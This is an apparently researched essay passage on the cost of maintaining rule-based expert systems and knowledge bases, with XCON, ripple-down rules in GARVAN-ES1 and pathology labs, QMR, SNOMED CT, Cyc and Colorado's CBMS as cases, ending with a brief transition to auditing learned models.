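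In *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011), Horridge and colleagues developed a measure of how hard a justification is to understand and tested it with people who used OWL, a standard language for ontologies. Even people trained in the language misjudged what followed from some sets of statements.

Justifications also explain only the conclusions a reasoner has drawn. When a conclusion is missing, as with SNOMED CT's misplaced amputation specimens, the reasoner has no justification to display. TEIRESIAS could at least list the rules that might have led to a missing conclusion and show why each had failed.

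## Changing a rule without breaking others

A maintainer who has traced an error to a rule still has to correct the rule without spoiling answers that were right. Davis and King expected this to be easy in a rule-based program, because the rules do not call one another. XCON was a much harder test of this idea than MYCIN, because Digital relied on XCON to process customers' orders and had to change the rules whenever its products changed.

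### XCON's growth from 750 to 6,200 rules

Carnegie-Mellon University delivered XCON to Digital in 1980 with about 750 rules. According to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, most members of the group Digital formed to take over maintenance were engineers without experience in artificial intelligence, and none knew OPS4, the language of the rules. They needed about a year, and a lot of help from the university, before they could maintain the program themselves, and by then it had about 1,000 rules. Digital later trained its maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

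The engineers could read every rule from the first day, so access to the knowledge was not enough. But some of the year must have gone into learning the language, and Polit doesn't separate that time from the time they needed to understand how the rules worked together.

Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON had 2,500 rules by the mid-1980s. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half of them changing every year, or about 12 every working day. It reports that XCON's performance was satisfactory but that the program was becoming harder to change.

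Customers would not have noticed the difficulty. According to Middlesex University's lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and saved Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The difficulty fell on the maintainers, and in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991) called XCON's maintenance problem a "nightmare".

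At this pace, even very careful editors would do some damage. Digital's maintainers changed about 258 rules a month. If 99 out of 100 edits were harmless, the chance of at least one harmful edit in a month would be 1 − 0.99²⁵⁸, or about 93 percent, and the maintainers could expect about 31 harmful edits a year.

### How a new rule changes what old rules do

UT Austin's *OPS-5 Rules*, a teaching page on the language OPS5, gives an invented rule in the style of XCON's. In English it amounts to this:

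> IF the current task is to assign a power supply to a cabinet,
> and the cabinet needs more than 5 amps,
> and it has more than 7 units of free space,
> THEN assign power supply PS101,
> delete the current task,
> reduce the free space by 7,
> and make the power cord the next task.

The condition about the current task, the deletion and the new task control which rules apply next. They make up much of this rule and have nothing to do with power supplies. According to the page, this is typical of OPS5.

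Suppose Digital brings out a processor that needs a larger power supply, PS202, which takes up 10 units of space. A maintainer copies the rule, adds the condition that the cabinet contains the new processor, and changes the numbers. This could affect other rules in several ways:

- The new rule tests all the facts that the old one tests and one more, so the engine prefers it. The old rule stops firing for cabinets with the new processor, which is what the maintainer wants. But if the added condition is too broad and covers the whole family of processors, the old rule also stops firing for cabinets that should still get PS101.
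- A cabinet that started with 20 units of free space now has 10 left instead of 13. If another rule adds a disk drive whenever more than 12 units are free, it no longer fires for this cabinet, although nobody has edited it.
- If the maintainer forgets to copy the last action, nothing makes the power cord the next task. All the rules about power cords are still correct, but none of them fires, and the computer may reach the customer without a cord.

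Comparing the new rule with the one it came from would show the missing action, but not the problem with the disk drive, which depends on a rule elsewhere in the file. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a report from the University of Maryland, lists similar complaints from programmers of large rule-based systems. Rules fired when they shouldn't have, or in the wrong order, and a program's behaviour was hard to change.

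Hubble Space Telescope staff had the same problem before the telescope was in orbit. They used OPS5 rules to turn astronomers' descriptions of their observations into the detailed parameters needed for scheduling. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, explain that the main author handed over the rules to a colleague with little previous experience of the project. The rules were grouped into files by function, so someone who wanted to add a rule about merging exposures could find several examples to follow, but it was difficult to work out what else the new rule might affect.

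Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed drawing a map of the rule base. It would link one rule to another if the first could create, change or delete a fact that the second tests. A rule base with n rules has at most n² links, and the share of these that exist measures how strongly the rules depend on one another. The map covers everything that could happen with any data, so it may include many links that never matter in practice. When they wrote, they had not yet built the program to draw it.

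Their measure suggests one reason a growing rule base can become harder to change. Suppose one in a thousand of the possible links between rules exists. In a base of 750 rules, each rule is then linked to 0.75 others on average, and the possible effects of a change tend to die out after a few steps. With 6,200 rules and the same share of links, each rule is linked to an average of 6.2 others, so a change could reach about 38 rules in two steps and much of the rule base in five.

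Builders can reduce the share of links, however, by dividing the rules into groups that have few facts in common. *A software engineering methodology for rule-based systems* (Jacob and Froscher, 1990) presents an algorithm that forms such groups automatically, so that maintainers can concentrate on the facts that pass between groups.

### RIME and XCON's later record

Digital decided to write a successor to XCON in a new rule language, RIME, short for "R1's implicit made explicit" (R1 was XCON's original name). Yen and colleagues explain that programmers of large rule bases usually leave implicit what job each rule does in the program, which makes the rules hard to understand and change. The power supply rule, for example, does not separate the facts about the product from the instructions that keep the program moving.

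Digital also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, who built a similar program for AT&T, say in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital did this partly because its product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain.

In *RIME*, Bachant (1988) describes the language as a programming methodology and reports that Digital did not fully understand the task XCON performed. People used the program every day and it performed well, but it had evolved and taken on more work over the years. The gaps in Digital's understanding became clear when the company considered building a tool to collect new knowledge for XCON. Its staff could read any of the rules but lacked a full account of what the rules did together.

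Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version might be to maintain. Programmers were still writing it, so the assessment could not draw on years of upkeep. The Middlesex notes describe the rewriting as expensive. In 1989 Barker and O'Connor, in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*, reviewed a decade of building configuration systems, beginning with XCON. Digital had therefore kept a large and constantly changing rule base accurate for years, but this took specially trained staff, a division of labour and an expensive rewrite.

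AT&T already knew about XCON's troubles when it built PROSE, its own program for configuring telephone equipment. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. PROSE stored most of its product knowledge as constraints. For example, two kinds of circuit pack have to share the seven slots in one type of shelf, so the number of packs of one kind can be at most seven minus the number of the other. A constraint like this doesn't delete facts or decide which task comes next, so someone reading it has much less to keep in mind.

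PROSE also provides some evidence for readable knowledge. Product experts needed only a little help to follow the constraints, and when they joined the developers in reviewing them, they often cleared up misunderstandings about how customers could order the product. The software also flagged many inconsistencies before anyone ran a test. But this is the builders' own account, and they do not say how many errors they found or how many hours they spent.

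### Re-running old cases

Programmers can look for unexpected effects without understanding how the rules interact. In regression testing, they rerun old cases after a change and compare the new answers with the old ones. If a stored order used to include a power cord and no longer does, the comparison reveals the fault, whichever rule caused it. The Brigham and Women's Hospital alert about lead tests might not have been broken for so long if the hospital had retested its other alerts after editing one.

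Like any test on cases, regression testing can find only faults that affect a stored case. More stored cases would help, but they also create more work, because a changed answer is not always wrong. When Digital replaced a component, the correct configuration changed for every stored order that contained it. Someone then had to decide which differences were intended and update the stored answers. With 12 rules changing every working day, this review could easily take longer than editing the rules.

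Changing a rule without breaking others would be much easier if a maintainer knew in advance which cases the edit could affect. In an ordinary rule base, an edit may affect almost any case.

### Why GARVAN-ES1 became hard to maintain

GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984 and wrote comments on about 6,000 thyroid reports a year to help general practitioners interpret the results. It grew to some 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. Gaines and Compton report in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that it was difficult to maintain by then. It had about a tenth as many rules as XCON and only had to choose a diagnosis, so XCON's size and complicated task cannot fully explain why rule bases are hard to change.

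Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, traced GARVAN-ES1's problems to the way experts explain themselves. An expert who gives a reason for a decision justifies why it is correct rather than reporting how they reached it, and the justification varies with the situation in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that situation, but it causes problems when a programmer takes it out of context and turns it into a general rule.

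A thyroid report shows how this can happen. T3 is one of the thyroid's hormones, and the free thyroxine index, or FTI, estimates the level of another. TSH is a pituitary hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Suppose T3 and the FTI are both low, and the program concludes diagnosis 32. The expert says it should be diagnosis 11, because TSH is high. This is a good reason to prefer 11 to 32 in this patient.

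But a free-standing rule that concludes diagnosis 11 whenever TSH is high would also fire for patients with quite different results. Another of the laboratory's rules, for example, concludes diagnosis 46 if TSH and T3 are high, the FTI is normal and the patient is taking antithyroid drugs. The programmer has to add conditions to the new rule to exclude these patients, and then more conditions for the next group it gets wrong. The rules become longer, and harder to change separately because each added condition depends on what the other rules do.

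### A correction to three rules

Compton and Jansen proposed a different structure, called ripple-down rules, that keeps each justification in its context. A new rule is an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, and the engine considers the exception only if that rule applies. Gaines and Compton print part of GARVAN-ES1 after its conversion to this form. Without the side branches, three of the rules look like this:

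- **Rule 0.00:** for every patient, conclude diagnosis 00, no thyroid disorder.
  - **Except, rule 2.32:** if T3 and the FTI are low, conclude 32.
    - **Except, rule 25.11:** if TSH is high, conclude 11.

In the last two names, the number before the point identifies the patient whose case led to the rule, and the number after it identifies the diagnosis. The program keeps these patients' records as "cornerstone cases". Patient 41 then arrives with low T3, a low FTI and high TSH.

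1. The engine starts at the top and works down. All three rules apply, and it gives the conclusion of the last one, which is 11.
2. The expert rejects this and enters the correct diagnosis, 15.
3. The program retrieves the case of patient 25, for whom someone wrote the rule that has just given the wrong answer.
4. It lists the relevant differences between the two patients. Patient 41 is sick and patient 25 is not. Patient 25 is marked as ovulatory and patient 41 is not. A separate field for borderline TSH contains "high" for patient 41 and is empty for patient 25.
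5. The expert chooses the first difference. The program adds rule 41.15 as an exception to rule 25.11: if the patient is sick, conclude 15.
6. The program checks the stored case. Patient 25 is not sick, so she still gets diagnosis 11. The program then stores patient 41's case with the new rule.

"If the patient is sick, conclude 15" would be absurd as a general medical rule. Patient 2 was also sick, and her correct diagnosis was 32. In an ordinary rule base the new rule would fire for her too. Here the engine never tests it, because her TSH was normal and rule 25.11 did not apply.

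Gaines and Compton point out that a new rule can change the answer only in cases that one existing rule was deciding, so the expert has to consider only the stored cases under that rule. Richards (2009) recounts in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* that Compton and Jansen nevertheless reran all the cornerstone cases after every change. In the strict form of the method, nobody deletes or alters a rule.

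Adding an exception lets the expert leave the conditions of rule 25.11 unchanged. If the expert narrowed them instead, some patients would no longer meet them and would go back to diagnosis 32. The expert would then have to think about the cases under both rules.

The stored cases protect old answers, but they can't show whether the new rule is right for other patients. The expert could have required any one of the three differences, any two, or all three, which makes seven possible rules. All seven give patient 41 the correct diagnosis and leave patient 25's unchanged, so the check would pass them all. They would give different answers for a future patient who is sick but also ovulatory, and the expert has to use medical knowledge to choose between them. If the choice is wrong, someone has to notice the wrong report before anyone can add another exception.

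Sometimes no condition can distinguish the new case from a stored one, because the two have the same recorded facts but different diagnoses. The expert then has to look for more information about the patient or accept that the available facts do not settle the diagnosis. An expert writing general rules from memory might never discover that the facts are insufficient.

### From GARVAN-ES1 to commercial laboratories

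The conversion reduced GARVAN-ES1 from about 650 complicated rules to about 550 simpler ones. Gaines and Compton report that experts went from being able to develop about two rules a day to ten an hour. At the old rate, 650 rules would take 325 working days, while 550 at the new rate would take 55 hours. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the people rebuilding the system already knew which diagnoses it had to cover and which test results mattered, while its original builders had to find this out as they went.

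PEIRS, a system for adding clinical comments to laboratory reports, is better evidence because its experts built most of it while it was in routine use. Kang, Preston and Compton write in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that it started work with about 200 rules and grew to about 1,800. An expert added all of the rules without help from a programmer, who was needed only at the beginning to decide how to represent the data. Digital's engineers, by contrast, needed about a year before they could take over XCON.

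Laboratories later bought commercial versions. According to Richards, 14 of them had built about 100 rule bases with a product called Labwizard and had used it to process about 30 million patient reports. A new rule took an expert about one minute on average, even in rule bases with thousands of rules. In one laboratory, experts added over 16,000 rules in 29 months while the software interpreted about six million cases, or about one new rule for every 375 cases. At a minute each, the rules would have taken about 270 hours, or roughly nine hours a month.

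Nobody had to read the whole rule base to achieve this. The expert looks at a report, decides that a comment is wrong, and compares the patient with one or more stored cases. The program uses the trace to find which rule gave the comment and where to attach the exception. The expert does not need to understand even the nearby rules. The method depends on being able to trace the steps to an answer, but the program does most of the tracing, and experts change the rule base only by adding to it.

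The method requires an expert to look at the reports. Richards describes each report as reviewed by two experts, one human and one machine, but an error that the pathologist overlooks will remain. Edwards tried to reduce this risk by having the program record which values had occurred with each conclusion. If a new patient had a value outside the recorded range, the program warned the pathologist that its conclusion might be wrong. The program needed extra knowledge to suppress pointless warnings, such as one about whether a male patient was ovulating.

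### Cases with more than one conclusion

The original method gives each case a single conclusion, but a laboratory report may need several comments. Kang and colleagues describe a later version in which the engine follows every branch whose conditions hold. This makes checking harder, because a new rule may apply to cases stored with rules on neighbouring branches. The expert has to make the new rule specific enough that it doesn't change any correct answers for those cases.

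The program picks one of these stored cases and asks the expert to choose a feature that distinguishes the new patient from it. It then crosses off every other case that the chosen condition also excludes, and repeats the question with one of the cases left. If each condition excludes four fifths of the remaining cases, three rounds are enough for 100 cases.

To test whether this would work on a larger scale, Kang and colleagues replaced the human expert with rules that a machine-learning program had derived from the data. They used three collections of cases, on chess, tic-tac-toe and GARVAN-ES1's thyroid reports. For each collection, they built rule bases from up to three quarters of the cases and tested them on the rest, repeating this with the cases in nine different orders.

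When the simulated expert used its rules to choose conditions, the resulting systems made about the same number of errors as the rules that the learning program derived directly from the same cases. The direct method was slightly better with a large number of cases. When the simulated expert chose conditions at random, the systems did worse, although every new rule had to pass the check against stored cases. So the structure protects what the system already gets right, but how well the system handles new cases depends on the conditions the expert chooses.

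The researchers did not analyze these differences statistically, and a simulated expert is a poor substitute for a person. On the thyroid data, for instance, a simulated expert that used only one relevant condition at a time sometimes did better than one that used all of them.

### Repetition and the missing overview

Critics can object that ripple-down rules make experts enter the same knowledge more than once. In an example from Richards, one rule concludes "frog" if the animal croaks, and another concludes "frog" if it eats flies and reproduces in water. A toad does all of these things, so both rules give the wrong answer, and the expert has to correct each one.

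Changing a system's purpose can also create repetition. Suppose five rules identify five animals, and the owner later wants the system to also classify each as an amphibian or a mammal. In the single-conclusion version, the expert has to override all five rules, bringing the total to ten. The version that allows several conclusions needs only eight, because one rule can cover all the mammals. New medical evidence that affects many diagnoses could create similar work.

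Richards replies that repetition has not been a major problem in practice. In trials and simulations, experts usually needed only two or three cases to write a precise enough rule. Commercial versions also let the expert make a correction once, and the software then adds it wherever the same mistake would occur. GARVAN-ES1 itself ended up with fewer rules than before.

The objection that nobody has a view of the whole is harder to answer. To find out when the system concludes diagnosis 15, a reader has to collect every rule with that conclusion, along with the rules above and the exceptions below each one. Most versions of the software let users browse the tree and list the rules behind each conclusion. Richards has also used a mathematical technique, formal concept analysis, to generate a hierarchy of concepts from the finished rules. This gives people an overview that nobody had to design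 in advance, but they still have to judge whether it makes medical sense.

Much of the evidence also comes from people who developed the method. Compton helped to invent it and co-wrote most of the studies that report its results, and Richards has worked on it for years. An independent survey supported the value of the commercial reports to general practitioners, but it covered how useful the comments were, not how much work the rules took. Stronger evidence is that laboratories kept expanding their rule bases after the supplier began to charge for each use, which would be surprising if upkeep had been a heavy burden. Still, none of these studies compared two teams maintaining the same system, one with ordinary rules and one with exceptions.

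It is also unclear how well the method would have worked for XCON. XCON's rules changed the facts as they built up a configuration, whereas the test results in a thyroid report stay the same while the engine looks for a diagnosis. An exception that selected a different power supply could therefore still have left too little space for a disk drive. Researchers have since applied ripple-down rules to configuration problems. But when Beydoun and Hoffmann developed a version in which the conclusions of one set of rules served as conditions in another, they found that changing a single concept made it difficult to keep the rest of the knowledge base consistent.

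## Keeping the knowledge up to date

A rule that was right when written can become wrong without anyone editing it. New research changes what doctors know about a disease, a legislature changes who qualifies for a benefit, or a manufacturer replaces a product. Digital changed about half of XCON's rules every year as its product range changed. In Boston, a new drug code alone stopped the amiodarone alert from firing.

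A rule's text doesn't change when the rule becomes outdated. A pharmacist reading the file can see that a rule gives half the usual dose to patients with poor kidney function, but has to look elsewhere to learn that a recent trial favoured a quarter. Upkeep therefore depends on people who follow the research, the codes or the law and can work out which rules each change affects.

Some knowledge bases need constant revision even when their subject doesn't change. Menzies (1999), in *Knowledge maintenance*, cites an expert system of Compton's that always needed one more important change. Menzies also disputes an assumption behind many maintenance tools, that flaws will be obvious and quick to correct once the knowledge is expressed clearly enough. For example, a program in Menzies's own research found errors that nobody had noticed in refereed journal theories about nerves and glands, by comparing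 the theories with the experimental data published in support of them.

### Updating QMR's disease profiles

QMR's profile of each disease listed the findings that patients with the disease may have. Each finding had an evoking strength, from 0 to 5, for how strongly it suggests the disease, and a frequency, from 1 to 5, for how many patients with the disease have it. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) prints the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, in which jaundice has an evoking strength of 1 and a frequency of 3. This means that alcoholic hepatitis is an unusual cause of jaundice, but roughly half of the patients who have it are jaundiced.

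Miller worked on the earlier program INTERNIST-1 and on QMR, which took over its knowledge base. A new disease profile took two to four weeks of full-time work. The contributor read between 50 and 250 journal articles, and could include a finding only if two separate groups of researchers had reported it from their own patients. The average profile had 85 findings.

In *Evaluation long-term maintenance of a large medical knowledge-base*, Giuse, Giuse and Miller (1995) measured how much such profiles change when updated. Five physicians who had not helped build the knowledge base, working independently, updated 15 profiles in total. A review group then revised each update, and its version served as the standard. The researchers counted every difference between each old profile and its final version.

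The process changed 16 percent of all entries, and up to 95 percent of the entries in a single profile. The two most common changes were revising the frequency of an existing finding and adding a new finding. Laboratory findings changed much more often than symptoms, patients' histories or the results of physical examinations. The main reason was new evidence in the medical literature. But the physicians cited publications from as far back as 1944, nearly three decades before work on the knowledge base began, so some changes may have filled old gaps.

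Miller estimates that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3 percent a year, or about one to three findings in a profile of average length. At those rates, 16 percent of the findings would change in roughly 6 to 17 years. The comparison with the 1995 study is loose, because that study also counted changes to the numbers attached to a finding.

The work was also uneven, which the average does not show. At least one profile needed almost complete replacement, and a reader could not have told this by looking at it. In the form that Miller prints, a profile has no dates or references, so a finding confirmed last month looks the same as one that nobody has checked for ten years.

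Jack Myers, the senior physician on the project, maintained the knowledge base almost daily. When the program misdiagnosed a patient whose disease a biopsy or autopsy had confirmed, he looked for a gap in the knowledge base. He filled the gap only if published research supported the change. This protected the profiles from repairs that fit a single case too closely, like the condition that TEIRESIAS suggested to Davis. Every two or three years the team reran its stored textbook cases to check that later changes had done no harm.

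The team also reviewed the literature on each disease from scratch every five to ten years, or sooner if major new information appeared. Legionnaires' disease, for example, was new in 1976, and its first profile relied on reports of individual patients. Myers redid the profile in 1980, after researchers had published larger studies. If a full review takes as long as writing a new profile, one person working full time could review only about 125 to 250 diseases in ten years.

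QMR's builders had kept this work manageable by choosing knowledge that changes slowly. Miller writes that the findings of an untreated disease have a half-life of decades to centuries, while the list of best treatments has a half-life of a few years. A more recent rule base for coaching people with chronic respiratory diseases does include recommendations that follow treatment guidelines. *Multidisciplinary Development and Initial Validation of a Clinical Knowledge Base* proposes updating this rule base every one or two years, because the main guidelines change annually, and repeating the internal validation after every major update.

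Readable profiles made QMR easier to hand over. The five physicians in the 1995 study were newcomers, but they could go through a profile entry by entry. In another study that Miller describes, experts at seven distant sites each wrote a profile of the same kidney disease from a standard set of 109 articles, and the results were remarkably similar. Changing a frequency from 3 to 4 takes seconds, but someone has to read the articles that justify the change, and the profile's format doesn't shorten that reading. By Miller's account, building and maintaining the knowledge base had taken about 50 person-years.

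### Confirmed errors that stayed in SNOMED CT

QMR's maintainers could correct an error as soon as they had the evidence, but in a terminology as large as SNOMED CT, an error can remain for years after experts have confirmed it. *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy* (Hao, Li and colleagues, 2024) followed up errors that the same group had found in earlier versions of the terminology.

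In six studies, experts confirmed 812 is-a relations that programs had suggested were missing from SNOMED CT. By September 2023, the American edition contained 368 of them (45 percent), either directly or through concepts in between. Another study confirmed 67 wrong is-a relations in the March 2022 version. The September 2023 edition still contained 48 of them (72 percent).

Nearly 90 percent of the missing relations came from versions that were at least four years old by September 2023, but SNOMED CT's editors may not have known about them for that long. The study that contributed the most missing relations (216) examined a version from 2019 and appeared in a journal in 2023. Specialists from the National Library of Medicine helped judge the relations in three of the six studies, so some of the results may have reached the maintainers early. Hao and colleagues do not say whether anyone reported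 each error. In the other three studies, a single physician decided which relations were missing, and a single physician also judged the wrong ones. The editors may have disagreed with some of these judgments.

To measure the harm, Hao and colleagues searched the records of about seven million Americans who had received care or tests related to COVID-19 or another acute respiratory illness. If an is-a relation is missing, a search for the broader disease leaves out everyone recorded under the narrower one, unless they qualify in some other way. Recall measures this loss as the number of patients the search finds divided by the number it should find. Wrong relations bring in patients who don't belong.

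| Search | Fault in the hierarchy | Patients found | Patients it should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthritis of the knee | Osteoarthritis of the knee missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Arthritis of the spine | Spondylosis missing | 197,609 | 945,118 |
| Traumatic blister | Infected traumatic blister of the trunk missing | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Toxic metabolic encephalopathy | Toxic encephalopathy wrongly included | 192,904 | 153,319 |
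| Dissecting aneurysm of a cerebral artery | Dissection of a cerebral artery wrongly included | 345 | 5 |

The search for arthritis of the knee found 47,552 of 660,907 patients, a recall of about 7 percent. A medical researcher who ran it would see no sign that more than 600,000 patients were missing. The missing relation in the blister example was of the same kind but did almost no harm, and for 16 of the 48 wrong relations there were no patients to find.

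Hao and colleagues also report that both kinds of error caused a statistically significant drop in the quality of searches. This was almost certain to happen, because a missing relation can only remove patients from a search and a wrong one can only add them. The sizes of the individual effects are more useful, because an editor with a backlog could sort it by the number of patients affected and fix the knee error before the blister error.

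The real backlog is probably much longer than the group's list. In one of the six studies, a program suggested 3,228 missing relations. A physician checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed 89. If the rest are as accurate, about 2,900 of the suggestions are correct, more than three times as many as experts confirmed in all six studies together.

Because SNOMED CT's relations are explicit, a program could look up all 812 suggested relations in a new release and count how many had appeared. This made the unfinished work visible and helped the editors rank it. But each suggestion still needs an expert's judgement and an editor's time. The 2023 edition still contained 48 wrong relations, although they were as easy to read as the 19 that the editors had corrected.

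### Cyc and its separate contexts

Cyc is by far the largest of the hand-built systems. Its founder, Lenat, reported in *CYC* (1995) that a person-century of work had produced about a million handwritten assertions about 100,000 concepts. They covered things too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that people have to be awake to eat. According to Liu in *Cyc*, the system had 30 million rules after 40 years, and had taken 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build. At one minute per rule, one person would need about 250 working years to read them all once.

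Most common-sense knowledge doesn't go out of date the way drug codes do. The difficulty for Cyc's builders was that statements that are true in most situations are often false in others. For example, you can usually see another person's nose but not their heart. But a surgeon can see a patient's heart during heart surgery, and nobody can see a nose in total darkness.

The builders first put all the assertions in one pool and tried to word each one so that it did not depend on the situation. Later they changed the language so that each assertion is labeled with the contexts in which it is true. Each context has its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that everyone involved can see and is more or less healthy. The knowledge base can then contain both "you can see people's noses" and "you cannot see anything", because they belong to contexts with different assumptions. An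 editor who wants to use an assertion in a new context has to include any assumptions from the original context that the new one doesn't share.

By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts, for situations such as a wedding, a camping trip or a supermarket. Doug Foxvog, a former architect of Cyc's ontology, explains that users create a context for their own project and choose which existing ones to include. They can keep different customers' data in contexts that cannot access one another. Separate contexts make upkeep easier, much as ripple-down rules do. Someone who adds facts about vampires to a fictional context does not have to check them against everything in Cyc about human biology.

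But separate contexts also remove a warning, because a checking program can't report a conflict between statements in contexts that are never considered together. A reader commenting on *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a notice about Liu's essay, recalled an example from a 1993 documentary. Cyc's knowledge implied that an electric shaver in someone's hand is part of that person, but it also included the fact that people have no electrical parts. The program therefore asked whether a man called Fred was still a person while he was shaving. This absurd question would lead a builder to the faulty idea about shavers. If the two pieces of knowledge had been in separate contexts, the program might never have asked it.

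Cyc's builders also gave up certainty factors, the numbers that at first recorded how likely each assertion was. Lenat describes how builders of expert systems end up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule slightly outweighs another, and says that this becomes unmanageable when dozens of people are inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. A number that one person chose to make a rule outweigh another may need to change when someone else edits the other rule. Cyc's builders replaced the numbers with explicit statements that one assertion is more likely than another, and the program weighed the arguments for and against a conclusion. An editor who reads such a statement can at least see which two assertions its author was comparing.

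Cyc's builders saved more work by writing general statements. Cyc had about a thousand occupations, and stating that surgeons are rarely masons, that doctors are rarely plumbers, and so on would have taken up to a million rules. Instead, one assertion says that two occupations are probably separate unless one is a kind of the other. An editor adding an occupation then only has to place it in the hierarchy. Lenat's stated aim was to build Cyc quickly, but fewer statements also leave less to maintain. However, a mistake in the general statement would affect every pair of occupations.

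Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) advertises Cyc as a system that explains itself transparently. Liu criticises the company for secrecy and says there is no evidence that Cyc has the general intelligence its builders hoped to achieve. *Obituary for Cyc* quotes Liu's view that all of Cyc's known commercial uses rely on standard methods, but also that Cycorp became financially stable for the long term. That suggests the company could at least afford the upkeep for the services it sold.

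The totals for Cyc combine the cost of adding knowledge with the cost of correcting it, so they can't show whether readability made upkeep cheaper. Lenat's account shows that the builders could see what was wrong with their methods and change them, even when this meant changing the whole language. People outside the company benefited much less from Cyc's transparency, because they couldn't check the knowledge without access to it.

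### Benefits law in Colorado's computers

Law should be easier to keep up with than medicine or common sense, because legislatures and agencies publish the correct rules. A maintainer can compare the coded rule with the legal text. In 2004 Colorado introduced the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which works out who qualifies for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits.

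Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into CBMS between September 2004 and April 2007. Citron, a law professor, cites the release notes in which the state recorded changes to the system's rule tables. If each of the 900 was a separate error, that is about 29 a month. Some of the examples harmed applicants, while others gave benefits to people who did not qualify:

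| What the incorrect rule did | When the state corrected it |
|---|---|
| Denied Medicaid to pregnant women because they were not in an approved facility | February 2005 |
| Refused to count phone bills as an expense for households seeking food stamps | April 2005 |
| Gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week | July 2005 |
| Excluded a child's relatives from Medicaid because the child received it | December 2006 |
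| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | February 2007 |
| Denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that the law did not contain | March 2007 |

Citron attributes these errors to programmers who translated the law incorrectly. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes most of the wrong rules in benefits systems of the period to mistakes or inattention. The examples therefore provide little evidence of how quickly correct rules go out of date. They better show how long a state can take to correct a rule after people notice that it is wrong.

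The consulting firm Deloitte identified 175 defects in the Medicaid rule table in 2005. State auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications and 41 percent of the Medicaid cases they sampled, though wrong rules may not have caused all of these errors. Patients and journalists exposed other errors. The *Denver Post* reported on the cancer rule on 16 May 2005, and the state corrected it almost 22 months later, in a release of 10 and 11 March 2007. According to Citron, the scale of the failure and the lawsuits that followed forced officials to spend heavily on finding and fixing the defective rules.

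In the meantime, the staff who processed applications entered false data to get the right result from the wrong rules. Officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds. These instructions also need upkeep, because once a programmer corrects a rule, the false data that cancelled out the old error can cause a new one. Menzies calls this the recursive maintenance problem, meaning that the knowledge people use to maintain a system also needs maintaining.

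CBMS also lacked a trace like MYCIN's. According to Citron, it kept no record of the facts and legal rules behind each small decision, so a person who lost benefits could not find out which rule was responsible. Staff reviewed the computer's decisions before they became final, but hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions got through. Citron thinks people's trust in computers reduces the value of such reviews. She warns that wrong rules with less dramatic effects would probably stay hidden for longer.

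Other states had similar trouble. Texas auditors found that the state's system made the wrong food stamp decision in four of six test cases. In California, a lawsuit alleged that more than 5,000 people had lost Medicaid because they had not renewed their eligibility that year, although neither federal nor state law required them to. Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology* says states still often launch these systems with known problems or without proper testing.

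CBMS is still running, and it is hard to update. In 2025, Congress made major changes to food stamps and Medicaid, and states had until December 2026 to adapt their systems. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that updating CBMS would cost about $60 million and that the contractor's usual schedule put the state at serious risk of missing the deadline.

Independent assessors examined the system between April and July 2025. They found that it was less modular than the state had been led to believe, and that its parts were so interdependent that even small changes were risky and expensive. Quick fixes had accumulated over years. Colorado decided that a rebuild would be safer than repairing the old system and would cost about as much, with early estimates of $140 million to $190 million over three to four years. The Georgetown account relies on interviews and correspondence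 with senior state officials, who had reason to defend the decision to rebuild. But the assessors' description resembles what happened at Digital, where XCON remained accurate while its rules became increasingly hard to change.

In Colorado, people could prove that particular decisions were illegal because the system's rules were written down and the law was published. An outside lawyer could find a correction in the release notes and identify the regulation that the old rule had violated. This gave courts, journalists and federal officials specific violations to act on, but the state was still slow to act, and later changes were still expensive.

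Some state agencies are experimenting with AI to administer benefits. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions one agency that claims its system taught itself all of the state's eligibility rules. If so, there may be no table of rules for a lawyer to compare with the law.

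## Finding errors in learned models

A learned model has no table of rules to read, but an auditor can look for errors by running it on cases, reading the reasoning it writes, searching the logs of what it has done, or trying to interpret the numbers inside it. The upkeep of hand-built systems suggests which of these methods will find the most errors, but the two kinds of system differ in ways that limit the comparison.

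### How learned models differ from rule bases

People wrote each of MYCIN's rules to mean something, so a specialist could ask whether the rule was true. The numbers in a large language model come from training, and nobody chose them to mean anything in particular. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) describes the difference as one of timing. People can read a rule-based system before it runs, and the rules fully determine what it will do with any input. Researchers have to work out what a language model's internal states mean afterwards, using separate tools that make errors of their own. A checking program such as COVER would have no written rules to compare in a language model. But XCON's maintainers found it hard to predict even though its rules determined everything it did.

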